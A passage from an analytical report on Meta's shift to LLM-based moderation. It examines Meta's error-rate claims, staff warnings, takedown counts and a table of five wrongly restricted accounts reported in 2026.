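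That could be an improvement, but it may not mean fewer wrongful removals. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. They catch 700, miss 300 and wrongly remove 200 harmless posts, making 500 mistakes in total. A model that catches 10% more violations catches 770 and misses 230. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, it makes 435, of which 205 are wrongful removals, slightly more than the reviewers made. If "errors" means only wrongful removals, the model makes 174 of them. Meta has not explained whether it means all mistakes or only wrongful removals.

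The 13% is also an average, so the models could be much better than people at recognising scams and worse at recognising reclaimed slurs. The result depends on whether the experts who judged the test posts knew the dialects in them.

Precision on Instagram improved between late 2025 and mid-2026, while Meta was introducing LLMs, but the published averages don't separate the LLMs' decisions from those made by older software or people.

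Errors may also be harder to correct once a model makes the decisions. Two human reviewers can interpret the same greeting differently, so a writer whose greeting was wrongly flagged has some chance on appeal. If the same model also handles the appeal, it will probably make the same mistake again. Successful appeals could then become rarer even if wrongful removals don't fall.

### Warnings from staff and mistaken restrictions

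Some Meta employees think the change is happening too fast. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a news summary of a Guardian investigation, reports that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. Staff said the automated tools handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and quickly removed legitimate content, leaving users with few ways to appeal. Meta replied that users can appeal and repeated its 13% and 10% figures.

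Employees can see faults hidden from outsiders, and the complaint about languages is consistent with what BSR found in Arabic. But people whose colleagues have just lost their jobs to a system may judge it harshly. The published summary gives no error rate to compare with Meta's.

The same summary cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. Some of the increase may be due to more people learning about the group and reporting to it, and the count doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes.

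Several mistaken restrictions reached the news in 2026. The first three cases in the table come from Wallace, and the other two come from *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

| Case | What happened | Was hate speech the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|
| President Lula's campaign, Brazil | Restricted accounts and mistranslated comments, which Meta blamed on technical errors | No |
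| No Kings, a US protest coalition | Instagram account suspended for about 90 minutes during a day of protests | No |
| A US Senate candidate in Florida | Page taken down, which Meta blamed on its automated systems | Not reported |
| An English-teaching business run from Portugal | Accounts flagged for deletion for alleged fraud and deception | No |
| JuneteenthNY, a community group | Accounts deleted over alleged child exploitation material, after hackers had seized them | No |

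Most of these cases provide little evidence about LLMs. Meta first attributed the No Kings suspension to unusually high activity on the account. The next day it said its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. In Brazil, one complaint was that automatic translation had turned "future prisoner" into "future president" in comments about Lula's opponent. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which it thought undermined Meta's technical explanation. According to Constantin, Meta said its older tools had made all five bans the New York Times asked about.

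The cases show how damaging a mistake can be when nobody reviews it properly. The couple who ran the teaching business had nearly a million followers. Meta rejected their appeal within a week and told them they could not ask for another review. Constantin describes the rejection as automated, although Meta had said that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

News coverage is a poor guide to how LLMs handle hate speech. Journalists notice when a president's campaign or a national protest movement loses access, and the New York Times could get some accounts restored by asking about them. Newspapers are unlikely to report that a model removed a friendly use of a slur from an account with 40 followers, so the lack of hate speech cases in the table is not evidence that such removals are rare.
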